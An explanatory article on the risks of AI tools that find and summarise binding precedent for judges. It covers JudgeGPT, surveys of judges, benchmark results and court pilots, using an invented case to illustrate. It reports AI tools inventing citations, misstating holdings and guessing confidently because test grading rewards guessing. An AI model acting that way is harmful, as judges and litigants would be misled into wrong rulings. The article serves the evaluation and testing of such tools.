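# Risks of AI tools that find and summarise binding precedent for judges

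## How precedent binds judges and how AI tools search it

Precedent tools are AI systems that find past rulings for a judge and summarise them. Pakistan's trial courts have one called JudgeGPT, which Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built with the country's judiciary and describe in *Courts of Tomorrow*. India's government told parliament in July 2026 that its Legal Research Analysis Assistant was in pilot testing, as the news agency IANS reported in *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). Some American judges use the AI features of Westlaw, a commercial database of legal materials. Judges and their clerks have always searched for earlier rulings, and the search matters because an earlier ruling can bind a judge to a particular outcome. A mistake about what that ruling decided, or whether it exists, can therefore lead the judge to decide a case wrongly.

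### What a lower court must follow

In an invented case, *Marsh v Dole*, Marsh rents a shop and falls a month behind with the rent. Dole, the landlord, changes the locks overnight without warning. A statute lets landlords retake premises "after reasonable notice" but does not define the phrase. The trial court finds for Dole. Marsh appeals to the High Court, which reverses the decision and holds that a landlord who gives no written notice has not given reasonable notice, even when the rent is overdue, and owes the tenant damages. Three paragraphs later, the High Court adds that the answer might be different if the tenant had already abandoned the shop.

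A year later a baker sues over the same issue in a trial court under the same High Court. The trial judge must follow *Marsh v Dole*, even if he or she thinks it is wrong, because it is binding precedent, which is a ruling of a higher court that a lower court must follow on the same point of law. The usual reasons for the rule are that two tenants in the same position should get the same answer, that landlords and tenants need to know the law before they act, and that the High Court would reverse a judge who didn't follow its ruling anyway. The rule binds judges only to the rulings of higher courts in their own court system. If the baker's shop were in another province, under another High Court, *Marsh v Dole* would be persuasive, meaning that the judge could adopt its reasoning but would not have to.

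Only part of the ruling binds. The statement about written notice decided the case, so it is the holding (also called the ratio). The remark about abandoned shops is a dictum, which later judges are free to ignore, because Marsh had not abandoned anything and the High Court did not need the remark to reach its result. The scope of the holding is less clear. Marsh got no notice of any kind, so a later judge could read the holding narrowly, as a rule that silence is not notice, and treat a spoken warning as an open question. Another judge could read the words "written notice" literally. Competent lawyers regularly argue about such questions, but a one-sentence summary can give only one reading, often without showing that another exists.

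Suppose a third tenant cleared out the stock, handed back the keys and left three months before the landlord changed the locks. The trial judge can distinguish *Marsh v Dole*, which means finding that the facts differ in a way that matters to the rule. The judge might find the dictum helpful but has to decide the point independently.

Suppose finally that the Supreme Court, in another dispute, decides that spoken notice is enough. This overrules *Marsh v Dole*, which is no longer good law. A ruling is good law if no court has overruled or reversed it and no statute has replaced it. (A court reverses a ruling on appeal in the same case and overrules it in a later one.) The text of *Marsh v Dole* doesn't change, so someone who reads only that judgment can't tell that it has been overruled. Lawyers therefore check a citator, a database that shows how later rulings have treated a given ruling.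 They also use pinpoint citations, which name the page or paragraph they rely on. A reader given "*Marsh v Dole*, paragraph 31" can check the claim in a minute instead of searching what may be forty pages. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites a federal court in Ohio that warned a lawyer it would disregard citations without pinpoints.

Civil-law countries start from a code instead. The French Civil Code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case, so a ruling of France's highest civil court does not formally bind a judge in a different dispute. In practice, judges mostly follow a settled line of rulings because a judgment that departs from it will probably be overturned on appeal. Exceptions include Germany, where decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court bind every court, and Brazil, where the Supreme Court can issue short numbered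 statements of its case law that lower courts must apply. This somewhat changes what a precedent tool needs to find. A French judge wants to know whether a line of rulings is consistent, while the judge in the baker's case wants one particular ruling and its later history.

### Why a language model can invent a case

A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). It assigns a probability to each possible token based on the text so far, picks one and adds it to the text. Developers first train the model on huge amounts of writing until its predictions fit that writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this training text provides only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

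That is enough for anything with a regular pattern, such as spelling. The shape of a legal citation is regular too: two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports and a page. Which number belongs to which names follows no pattern at all. It is as arbitrary as a person's birthday, which is OpenAI's example, and a model without the right number can still produce one that looks right. The result is a fabricated citation, a reference to a ruling, or to a passage in a ruling, that does not exist. Some are half real. Liu and colleagues give the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at volume 995, page 348 of the Federal Reporter. There is a case on that page, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

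*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can be used to sort statements by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Where the training text offers no way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones, the model fails at sorting and therefore also at writing.

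For arbitrary facts the result is more specific. Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them that contain a fact found nowhere else in the training text. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. δ is usually small after the first stage of training. The corrections are often minor. For birthdays, m is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point, and with a billion examples the third is about the same. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model can be expected to get roughly a fifth of birthdays or more wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who reasoned that a sample with many things that appear only once has probably missed many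 others.

A High Court ruling on shop leases could easily appear only once in the training data, whereas thousands of documents repeat the citation of a famous constitutional case. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), makes the same distinction and finds no statistical reason for this first stage of training to produce errors about facts that appear more than once. Its example of such facts is references to books and articles, which chatbots were already notorious for inventing, so rarity cannot fully explain these errors.

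The other part of the explanation is grading. Developers tune their models against tests, and most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. OpenAI gives the example of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by right answers puts the older model first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence level t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 an error loses nine points, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Something like this seems closer to a judge's interests, because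 a judge who relies on a false authority may have to withdraw a ruling, while one who is told that there is no authority on a point loses some time looking further.

How often models invent cases depends heavily on what people ask them to do. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the name and number did not match. The rate was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and rose again to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates are lower bounds, because a real case cited for something it does not say was not counted as false. They are also of little use for predicting how models released since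 would perform, because they show no steady trend.

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, report a much worse result. They asked models to supply case authorities without any documents to search. On the tasks that depended most on finding the right authority, 20 of 21 models gave concrete but wrong or poorly matching answers more than 94% of the time. The two results are compatible because a model drafting a document is fairly free to cite whichever cases its training covered well, while Chen and colleagues were looking for particular ones. A judge usually needs a particular ruling too, the one that controls the case, so it is not enough for the cited ruling to be real.

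### Searching first: how JudgeGPT works

The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document collection and a language model answers from the passages found. JudgeGPT works this way. Mehmood and colleagues describe a three-tier system of trial courts, provincial High Courts and a Supreme Court. They report that 2.26 million cases were pending in 2024, about 82% of them in the trial courts, and that the country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, which explains the demand for the tool. They gave JudgeGPT to judges in a randomised trial with 1,559 participants, and districts with more trained users went on to resolve more cases.

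JudgeGPT searches a collection of 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. Of the opinions, 2,670 come from the Supreme Court, 7,539 from the Lahore High Court and 8,627 from the High Court of Sindh. The remaining 109,456, about 85%, come from easylaw.ai, a database that Pakistani judges commonly use when drafting judgments. The opinions date from 1900 to 2024. The first kind of error can occur because a search cannot find a ruling that the collection lacks. Some of the judges in the trial began their training in February 2025. If the Supreme Court had overruled an old case that January, a collection ending in 2024 would have contained the old case but not the decision overruling it. The mix of courts creates a separate problem. Mehmood and colleagues call the higher courts' decisions "binding or highly persuasive" for trial courts, and which of the two applies depends on where the judge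 sits. A trial judge in Karachi must follow the High Court of Sindh but can choose whether to follow the Lahore High Court.

Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts each document into passages of about 1,000 tokens, or roughly two pages. Neighbouring passages share 128 tokens, so a sentence at the boundary usually appears whole in at least one of them. A judgment of 10,000 tokens becomes a dozen passages. If *Marsh v Dole* were in the collection, the facts might be in the second passage, Dole's losing argument in the fifth, and the holding in the ninth, with the dictum just after it. The search then ranks each passage separately, so the model can receive the page where the High Court sets out Dole's argument without the page where it rejects it. This can lead to a misrepresented holding, where a real ruling is cited for something it does not say. A summary can also misrepresent the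 holding by presenting the dictum about abandoned shops as a firm exception to the rule.

When a judge types a question, JudgeGPT turns it into search terms and ranks the passages with BM25, a standard keyword formula. BM25 raises a passage's score for each search term it contains. Rare terms add more than common ones, each repetition of a term adds less than the last, and long passages are marked down somewhat because they contain more words of every kind. The formula matches only words, so if the search term is "lockout" and the High Court wrote "exclusion from the premises", the passage scores nothing for that term. The software may or may not choose terms that match the court's wording, and the judge's own wording affects the result either way. BM25 also takes no account of which court gave a ruling or whether the ruling is still good law, so a tool needs some further check, such as a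 citator, for both. Success at this step is measured by recall, the share of the relevant items that a search finds. Low recall is hard for the judge to notice because the passages that did come back may look relevant.

JudgeGPT then sends the model the judge's question and the ten highest-ranked passages, which total about 10,000 tokens. The tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which can take in 128,000 tokens at once, including the recent conversation, so the limit of ten is a design choice. The eleventh passage does not affect the answer, however important it is. The ten passages can also come from fewer than ten rulings.

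The model also receives standing instructions that judges can neither see nor edit. In them, the developers describe the model's job as helping a Pakistani judge with research, summaries, drafting and translation, and tell it to "make sure to only cite cases given to you". This makes fabricated citations less likely but not impossible, because the model still writes by prediction and, as Mehmood and colleagues note, draws on its original training as well as on the retrieved passages. When the search finds nothing useful, the model can still produce a fluent answer. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that ordinary grading rewards guessing even when a search has failed.

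*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a preregistered evaluation in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and a separate study in which general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. Because the figures come from different studies, comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much retrieval reduces hallucination. Even the lowest of these rates, about one query in six, is high for a judge with dozens of questions a week.

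The answer includes footnotes that link to the retrieved passages. These links are the most useful safeguard in the design. A judge who clicks one can spot a fabricated citation almost at once. Spotting a misrepresented holding takes more work, since the judge may have to read the surrounding pages to see whether the court was stating the law or describing an argument. A ruling that the search missed has no footnote to check. The safeguard also depends on judges making a habit of opening the links. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out, which psychologists call automation bias, and a page full of footnotes may well encourage it.

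### How many judges use AI for research

The best count so far comes from the US federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a short survey in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, with each group sampled in proportion to its size. They received 112 responses. Linna, who co-led the study, says in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, to the team's knowledge, it is the first such survey to use a random sample of federal judges.

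Over 60% of those judges had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Only 1.8% reported using AI to make decisions, and 4.5% to inform them. The most widely used tool was Westlaw's AI research feature, which 38.4% had tried, ahead of ChatGPT at 28.6%. That preference probably reduces the risk of fabricated citations, because such products can search real cases, but Jaitley and colleagues point out that errors in summarising a holding are harder to remove. Judges sometimes use AI under time pressure. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool in the middle of a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

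Some judges in the survey also gave inconsistent answers about whether they used AI. When asked about specific tools, 38.4% of judges answered "never" for every one, but when asked later what they used AI for, 51% said they did not use it in their work. Fifteen judges reported using at least one tool and then said they did not use AI, including three who had reported weekly use. Jaitley and colleagues suggest an oversight or very light use. Some judges may also not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI.

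AI research can also reach a judge second-hand. Judges reported more AI legal research by others in their chambers (39.8%) than by themselves, and they may not know about all of it. One judge uses no AI tools but has a spouse who uses them and passes on the findings. Another described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases cited in the AI memo were fake. About a quarter of the judges had no official policy on AI in chambers, and 45.5% said their court administration had offered no training.

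These figures may not hold beyond the 112 judges who answered. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, but it covers only random sampling error. It assumes that the judges who answered resemble the 390 who did not, and nobody can check that with a response rate of 22.3%. Judges who were enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, or users may have stayed silent because they did not want to reveal their use. The "over 60%" who had used an AI tool amounts to 69 judges. The true share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the judges who did not answer had ever used one, to 91%, if all of them had. For weekly or daily use, the lowest possible share is 5%.

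Neither extreme is likely, and the reported figures are a reasonable first estimate. The survey firmly establishes only that dozens of federal judges have used these tools in their work, and that legal research is the most common use among those who answered. It has too few responses to compare types of judge. Only six appeals judges replied, and the apparent gap in weekly or daily use between bankruptcy judges (32.2%) and district judges (13.9%) is based on ten users in the first group and six in the second. The survey also does not cover state courts, where most American judges sit.

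## Testing a tool before judges rely on it

Before a court gives judges a tool for finding and summarising precedent, it needs to know how often and in what ways the tool fails on the questions its judges ask. The court can find out by asking the tool questions whose answers the court already knows and counting each type of failure. A vendor's demonstration isn't enough, because the vendor picks the questions.

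### What to count

A court should count at least five kinds of failure separately instead of relying on a single accuracy score, because judges will notice some failures far more easily than others. The examples here use *Marsh v Dole*, the invented ruling on shop leases.

| Failure | Test question | The tool fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | Any question that calls for citations | a case it cites, or a passage it quotes, does not exist |
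| Misrepresented holding | What did *Marsh v Dole* decide about abandoned shops? | it presents the dictum as a binding rule |
| Missed controlling case | Can a landlord lock out a baker who owes a month's rent? | the answer leaves out *Marsh v Dole* |
| Outdated law | The same question, after the Supreme Court has accepted spoken notice | it still requires written notice |
| Wrong refusal | The baker's question again | it gives no answer although the ruling is in its collection |

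A tool's error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per citation or per answer. If an answer cites eight cases and misdescribes one, the error rate is one in eight per citation but 100% per answer. The rate per answer is more useful to a judge, since the decision may depend on the misdescribed case.

If the collection lacks the controlling case, a good tool reports that it found nothing, and the judge looks elsewhere. *Commit or Abstain?* measured how often language models do this, using 5,314 multiple-choice questions from CaseHOLD. Each question shows a passage from an American judgment and asks which of five holdings the court gave for a case it cited. In 1,670 of the questions, the study replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was a sixth option, "none of these". Six ordinary language models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those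 questions. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev also wrongly chose "none" in 26% of the questions where the correct holding was listed, while no ordinary model made that mistake in more than 8%.

A court has to decide how to weigh these two errors against each other. Suppose judges ask 1,000 questions and the collection lacks the controlling case for 100 of them. At those rates, Jev would offer a wrong authority about 8 fewer times than the best ordinary model but cause at least 160 more needless searches. That is worthwhile only if a wrong authority does roughly 20 times as much harm as a needless search. If the collection lacked the case for half the questions, the break-even figure would fall to between two and three, so a court also needs some idea of how often its judges ask questions the collection doesn't cover. Both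 break-even figures exclude wrong picks made when the right holding was available.

### Building the test set

A court can most easily find questions with known answers in its own past work. A trial court can take motions that later went to appeal, turn the legal issue in each into the question a judge would have typed, and record which ruling the appeal court treated as controlling. The answer key should give that ruling, the paragraph that contains the holding, the date on which the answer was correct, and every reading of the holding that a careful lawyer would accept. For *Marsh v Dole*, the key would list both the narrow reading (silence is not notice) and the literal one (notice must be in writing).

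Questions drawn from real files show how the tool would do in ordinary use. A court also needs hard questions, such as ones about overruled cases, but it should score them separately because they would distort the overall score. Some of the hard questions should contain a mistake. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked commercial tools for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached solar panels. Judges' questions can contain less obvious mistakes, especially when a judge takes a premise from a party's brief. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, describe a recent model that accepted a false account of a Supreme Court holding and reasoned from it.

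The court should write the questions and the answer key before anyone sees the tool's answers, and keep both from the vendor. Magesh and colleagues also preregistered their questions, filing them publicly before the test, so they could not quietly drop any that spoiled the result. It also helps to ask some questions twice in different forms. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) did this with Lexis+ AI, a product of the legal publisher LexisNexis. Half of the tool's answers to 24 questions about state law changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of as part of a survey of all states.

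Grading the answers is most of the work in testing a tool. Automated citation checkers can confirm that a case exists, but a lawyer has to read the case to tell whether it supports the answer, and lawyers disagree. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth reviewer grade 48 answers without seeing the original grades. The two sets of grades matched on 85.4% of the answers, which is good for this sort of task. But because they differed on about one answer in seven, a gap of two or three percentage points between two tools probably doesn't show that one is better.

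The answer key can be wrong as well. Afane and colleagues tested tools against a compilation of state unemployment insurance law that attorneys at the US Department of Labor had spent more than six months preparing. In 181 answers, STARA, a research tool from Stanford, reported a legal provision that the compilation did not list. The researchers read the statutes and found that 135 of those answers were right. A court should expect some errors in its own key, and should recheck disputed answers for every tool it is comparing. Rechecking only one tool's apparent errors can raise that tool's score without changing the others.

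### How many questions are enough

Suppose a tool answers all 300 test questions correctly. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a tool that errs now and then can have a lucky run. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

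If a tool makes no errors on a set of test questions, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives an approximate upper limit on its error rate, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 questions, the limit is 1%. In a court where 50 judges each ask 20 questions a week, a 1% error rate would mean ten wrong answers a week.

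| Test questions | Highest plausible error rate, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate, one error found | Chance that a tool with a 5% error rate makes no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% | 21% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | almost none |

A test with 30 questions can show that a tool is bad. A tool that errs on a third of questions would make about ten errors and has almost no chance of making none. But a perfect score on 30 questions is weak evidence that a tool is good, since one that errs on 5% of questions would get a perfect score about a fifth of the time. Thirty questions are also too few to rank tools reliably. If one tool errs on 17% of questions and another on 33%, the worse tool will do at least as well as the better one about one time in ten.

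The same limits apply to each part of a larger test. If 30 of the 300 questions concern overruled cases and the tool gets them all right, the court has shown only that its error rate on overruled cases is probably below 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent and resemble the ones judges will ask. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions provide much less evidence than 300 separate questions, and questions about contract law don't test how the tool handles bail.

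### What independent tests have found

The range of 17% to 33% that *Commit or Abstain?* cites comes from Magesh and colleagues, who put 202 questions to three commercial products between March and May 2024. They took 40 questions word for word from existing question sets and wrote or adapted the other 162. Of the 202, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exams. 70 depended on a particular court or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

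"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that did not support the claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. This definition of hallucination is much wider than the one used in some marketing. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. One Lexis+ AI answer about abortion law linked to a real case that was still good law, but took from it a standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

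Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate, 18% incomplete and 17% hallucinated. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 42% of the questions and hallucinated on 33%. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances for error. The third product, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on about one question in six, as Lexis+ AI did, but gave incomplete answers to 62%. Close to half of its full answers were hallucinated, so a court that compared only the overall hallucination rates would have wrongly judged the two products equally safe.

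With 202 questions, random error is about 5 percentage points either way for the lowest rate and 6 or 7 for the highest, so the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large to be chance. The rates may not describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose many questions to probe known weaknesses, but they also found substantial error rates on general research questions. LexisNexis disputed the result. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, its chief product officer said the company's own analysis "suggests a much lower rate of hallucination". The better objection now is the study's age. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. A court shouldn't use its figures to predict how a current product will perform.

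Afane and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the first one, tested newer features of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI that survey the law of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance statutes. Westlaw was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's recall was 91%, so it found most of the provisions, but its precision was only 50%, so half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI had a precision of 69% but a recall of only 29%, so a judge using it would have missed about seven provisions in ten.

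STARA scored 83%, or 92% after the researchers corrected the answer key. Some of them had helped to build STARA, and they did the full correction only for its errors, so 83% is the fair figure to compare with the other tools' scores. In a smaller check of three questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were also correct. Westlaw was at a further disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers left out background they gave the other tools, but a judge would face the same limit. The study covers statutes in one field, and finding a statute is a different task from finding the ruling that controls a case.

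Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested legal research more broadly in *VLAIR* (2025). It put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that all four systems scored higher than the lawyers but struggled with questions involving several jurisdictions. Alexi claims in a press release that it scored 80% on accuracy against the lawyers' 71%, figures it selected from the Vals report. If these figures are right, a court should test its existing research methods alongside the tool, because clerks also make mistakes. Even at 80%, though, one answer in five would be wrong. The specialised products sometimes gave no answer. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports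 technical failures on four questions for Counsel Stack and three for Midpage, as well as cases where a product reported that it could not find the right documents.

Vals AI's benchmark of legal research tools lacks results for the products that judges are most likely to have. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are absent, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

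The most recent evidence on Westlaw is less systematic. In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked its survey tool to compare several states' open meeting laws. For Pennsylvania, it analysed a pension funding law instead, and it gave no answer for Tennessee, which does have an open meeting law. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, also made mistakes but gave a substantially better answer for at least seven of ten states. When asked in an earlier task to list every federal crime in the US Code, the Westlaw tool invented 121 provisions. Ho also co-authored both the 2025 study and the unemployment insurance study, so these findings don't come from three separate groups. A court decision provides some outside confirmation. LLRX cites an April 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, another AI product from Westlaw's owner, apparently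 after August 2025. A single brief shows that errors still happen, but not how often.

None of these tests gives an error rate for the case-law research features that Westlaw and Lexis now sell to courts. According to Ho and Martin, both companies have opted out of other efforts to compare products. A court that is about to buy has more leverage than a researcher, because it can require a test on its own questions as a condition of the contract.

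### What the court pilots tested

Courts have begun to pilot AI tools, but a pilot tests only what the court chooses to measure. No court has yet published a test of how accurately such a tool finds and summarises precedent.

| Pilot | Use | What the court measures | What remains untested or unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior Court of Québec | 22 judges, nine AI agents for narrow tasks | Usage, judges' opinions, ten test questions per agent | Finding precedent and summarising holdings |
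| Learned Hand, Los Angeles | About six civil judges, for research, summaries and draft rulings | Quarterly reviews | Detailed criteria and accuracy results |
| Learned Hand, Michigan Supreme Court | In use since summer 2025 | No published measure | Accuracy results |
| Crown Court, England and Wales | Planned assistants for research and case analysis | Controlled trials before any rollout | The level of accuracy required |

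The fullest account is the Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report, Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). For 98 days, from December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteer judges used nine agents, each a version of Microsoft's Copilot set up for one job. Four searched a statute or code, and one searched the court's internal handbook on family law. The others translated, improved writing, corrected the form of citations and solved computer problems. None searched case law. The court also configured the agents to refuse to draft judgments, interpret legal texts, give legal opinions or summarise long documents. These limits left few opportunities for an agent to misrepresent a holding, so the pilot could not show how often that would happen. The court acknowledges that the limits were not fully effective. Six of the 19 judges who answered the final survey had used the agents to summarise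 texts or documents, though the ban covered only long ones.

Staff put ten questions to each agent. The five agents that quoted legal texts reproduced the expected passage word for word all 50 times. By the arithmetic above, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6% for the group and 26% for any single agent. The agents did worse on completeness. The Bankruptcy Act agent gave a complete answer to 80% of its questions, the Criminal Code agent to 50% and the family law agent to 40%. An answer can therefore quote the law accurately and still leave out something the judge needs. The court notes that its staff wrote the questions in an idealised form and graded the answers by the author's own expectations, and that judges' real questions would probably be harder.

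The citation agent answered nine of its ten questions correctly. On the tenth, about a journal article, it invented the author's first name. Its average score was still 8.8 out of 10, which is a good reason to report fabrications separately from the average. One error in ten questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to 39%.

The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations across the whole project, including the tests, and calls the problem "marginal and contained" in relation to 893 sessions. The count of hallucinations includes only those that somebody noticed and recorded. The 893 sessions are also the wrong total for assessing legal research, because 633 of them were with the writing and translation agents and only 220 were with the agents that searched legal texts or corrected citations. If nine hallucinations had all occurred in those 220 sessions, the documented rate would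 be about 4%.

In the final survey, 74% of the judges agreed that the answers were reliable enough for preparatory work, while 21% said that the agents had sometimes pointed them in a wrong or misleading direction. In an earlier survey, 71% of respondents thought that another product, the CAIJ Companion from a Québec legal information centre, was more reliable for legal research. The pilot didn't test the Companion on set questions. The court had dropped a planned control group because of the work involved, so the pilot, unlike the randomised JudgeGPT trial, can't show what the judges would have done without the tools.

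Before launch, Microsoft replaced the language model underneath the agents, GPT-4.0, with GPT-4.1. Their behaviour changed enough that the court had to retest all nine and delay the start by several weeks. It later had to reconfigure and retest some of them because of bugs. A test result applies only to the version tested, and a vendor may change the version without asking. A court should therefore keep its test set, run it again after each update and record which version produced which answers. Québec found this hard because it had no AI specialists of its own.

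Ho and Martin propose that the US federal judiciary run a shared testing site where judges can put the same question to several models and compare the answers with conventional research and known outcomes. Stanford runs a similar site, without the legal test questions, for nearly 40,000 people. Stanford's site needs one or two full-time engineers, some part-time and contract help, and tens of thousands of dollars a month for the models. State courts already have a smaller version in the National Center for State Courts' *AI sandbox*, a secure site where judges can try out prompts and documents. Trying a tool this way is a good introduction, but it doesn't measure the tool's performance unless someone has prepared test questions and answers.

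The AI clerk that Learned Hand, a company founded in 2024, sells to courts is closer to the tools that Québec left out. It combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) report in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* that the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000. Judges and their research attorneys use the tool to do research, summarise motions and draft tentative rulings. In Riverside County, seven attorneys are trying it under a $10,000 agreement, mainly for research memos. The court there has set no threshold for expanding its use.

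Los Angeles officials would not describe their evaluation criteria in detail. A spokesperson said that the court holds the tool to the same expectations as law clerks, including "accurate legal research" and "sound analysis", but a court can't measure either until it decides what counts as an error and how many errors it will accept. Accounts of the testing also differ. The spokesperson told Mihalovich and Johnson that the court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, separately from live cases. This is a sensible way to get known answers, although the contract also permits tests on live cases. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* describes judges reviewing and editing AI drafts before they become tentative rulings, which sounds like live use.

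The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by late May 2026. It also advertises Deep Verify, a feature that it says checks every sentence of a draft order against the cited sources. If that works as described, it should catch many invented authorities and some misrepresented holdings. It would not catch the omission of a controlling case, because a draft can accurately reflect every source it cites and still leave that case out. KFI AM 640 reports the founder as saying that courts in ten states, including the Michigan Supreme Court, use the product. Adoption by a state's highest court may reassure other courts, but it does not show how often the tool is wrong.

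The Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases in England and Wales, is at an earlier stage. Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown Court* reports that the Ministry of Justice will develop assistants for routine casework, including research and case analysis, and try them in "highly controlled environments" before any wider use. The ministry promises that the trials will set clear standards for safe and ethical use, but its announcement gives no figure for acceptable accuracy. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has asked the ministry to evaluate the pilot thoroughly and publish the results.

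## Finding the controlling case

When a precedent tool's search misses the ruling that binds the judge, the model answers from whatever else the search found, and the answer can mislead the judge even if every citation in it is real. De Martim (2026) argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that, because of retrieval, legal AI tools that used to make up citations now tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete. De Martim reasons from legal theory and doesn't count errors, but the Lexis+ AI answer about abortion law that Magesh and colleagues recorded fits this description well.

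### How an answer with 75% recall can be wrong

Suppose the baker owes a month's rent. The landlord tells the bakery's manager in person that the locks will change in ten days, and then changes them. The baker sues for damages. A complete answer requires four rulings, all invented for this example.

| Ruling | Court | Holding |
|---|---|---|
| *Marsh v Dole* | High Court | Notice must be in writing |
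| *Osei v Hart* | High Court | The tenant must have at least seven days |
| *Lind v Carver* | High Court | Telling the shop's manager counts as telling the tenant |
| *Pell v Strand Estates* | Supreme Court | Spoken notice is enough, which overrules *Marsh v Dole* |

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Pell*, the baker should lose, because the landlord gave the manager ten days' spoken notice. But the tool returns only *Marsh*, *Osei* and *Lind*. The judge typed "told" and "changed the locks", while the Supreme Court used "oral intimation" and "re-entry". The search therefore ranked *Pell* fourteenth, and the model receives only the top ten passages. The tool answers that the landlord owes damages because nobody gave the baker written notice.

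The search found three of the four relevant rulings and nothing irrelevant, so its recall is 75% and its precision is 100%. A judge who opens every link will find real rulings, accurate quotations and fair summaries, but will still decide for the wrong party because the missing ruling is the controlling one.

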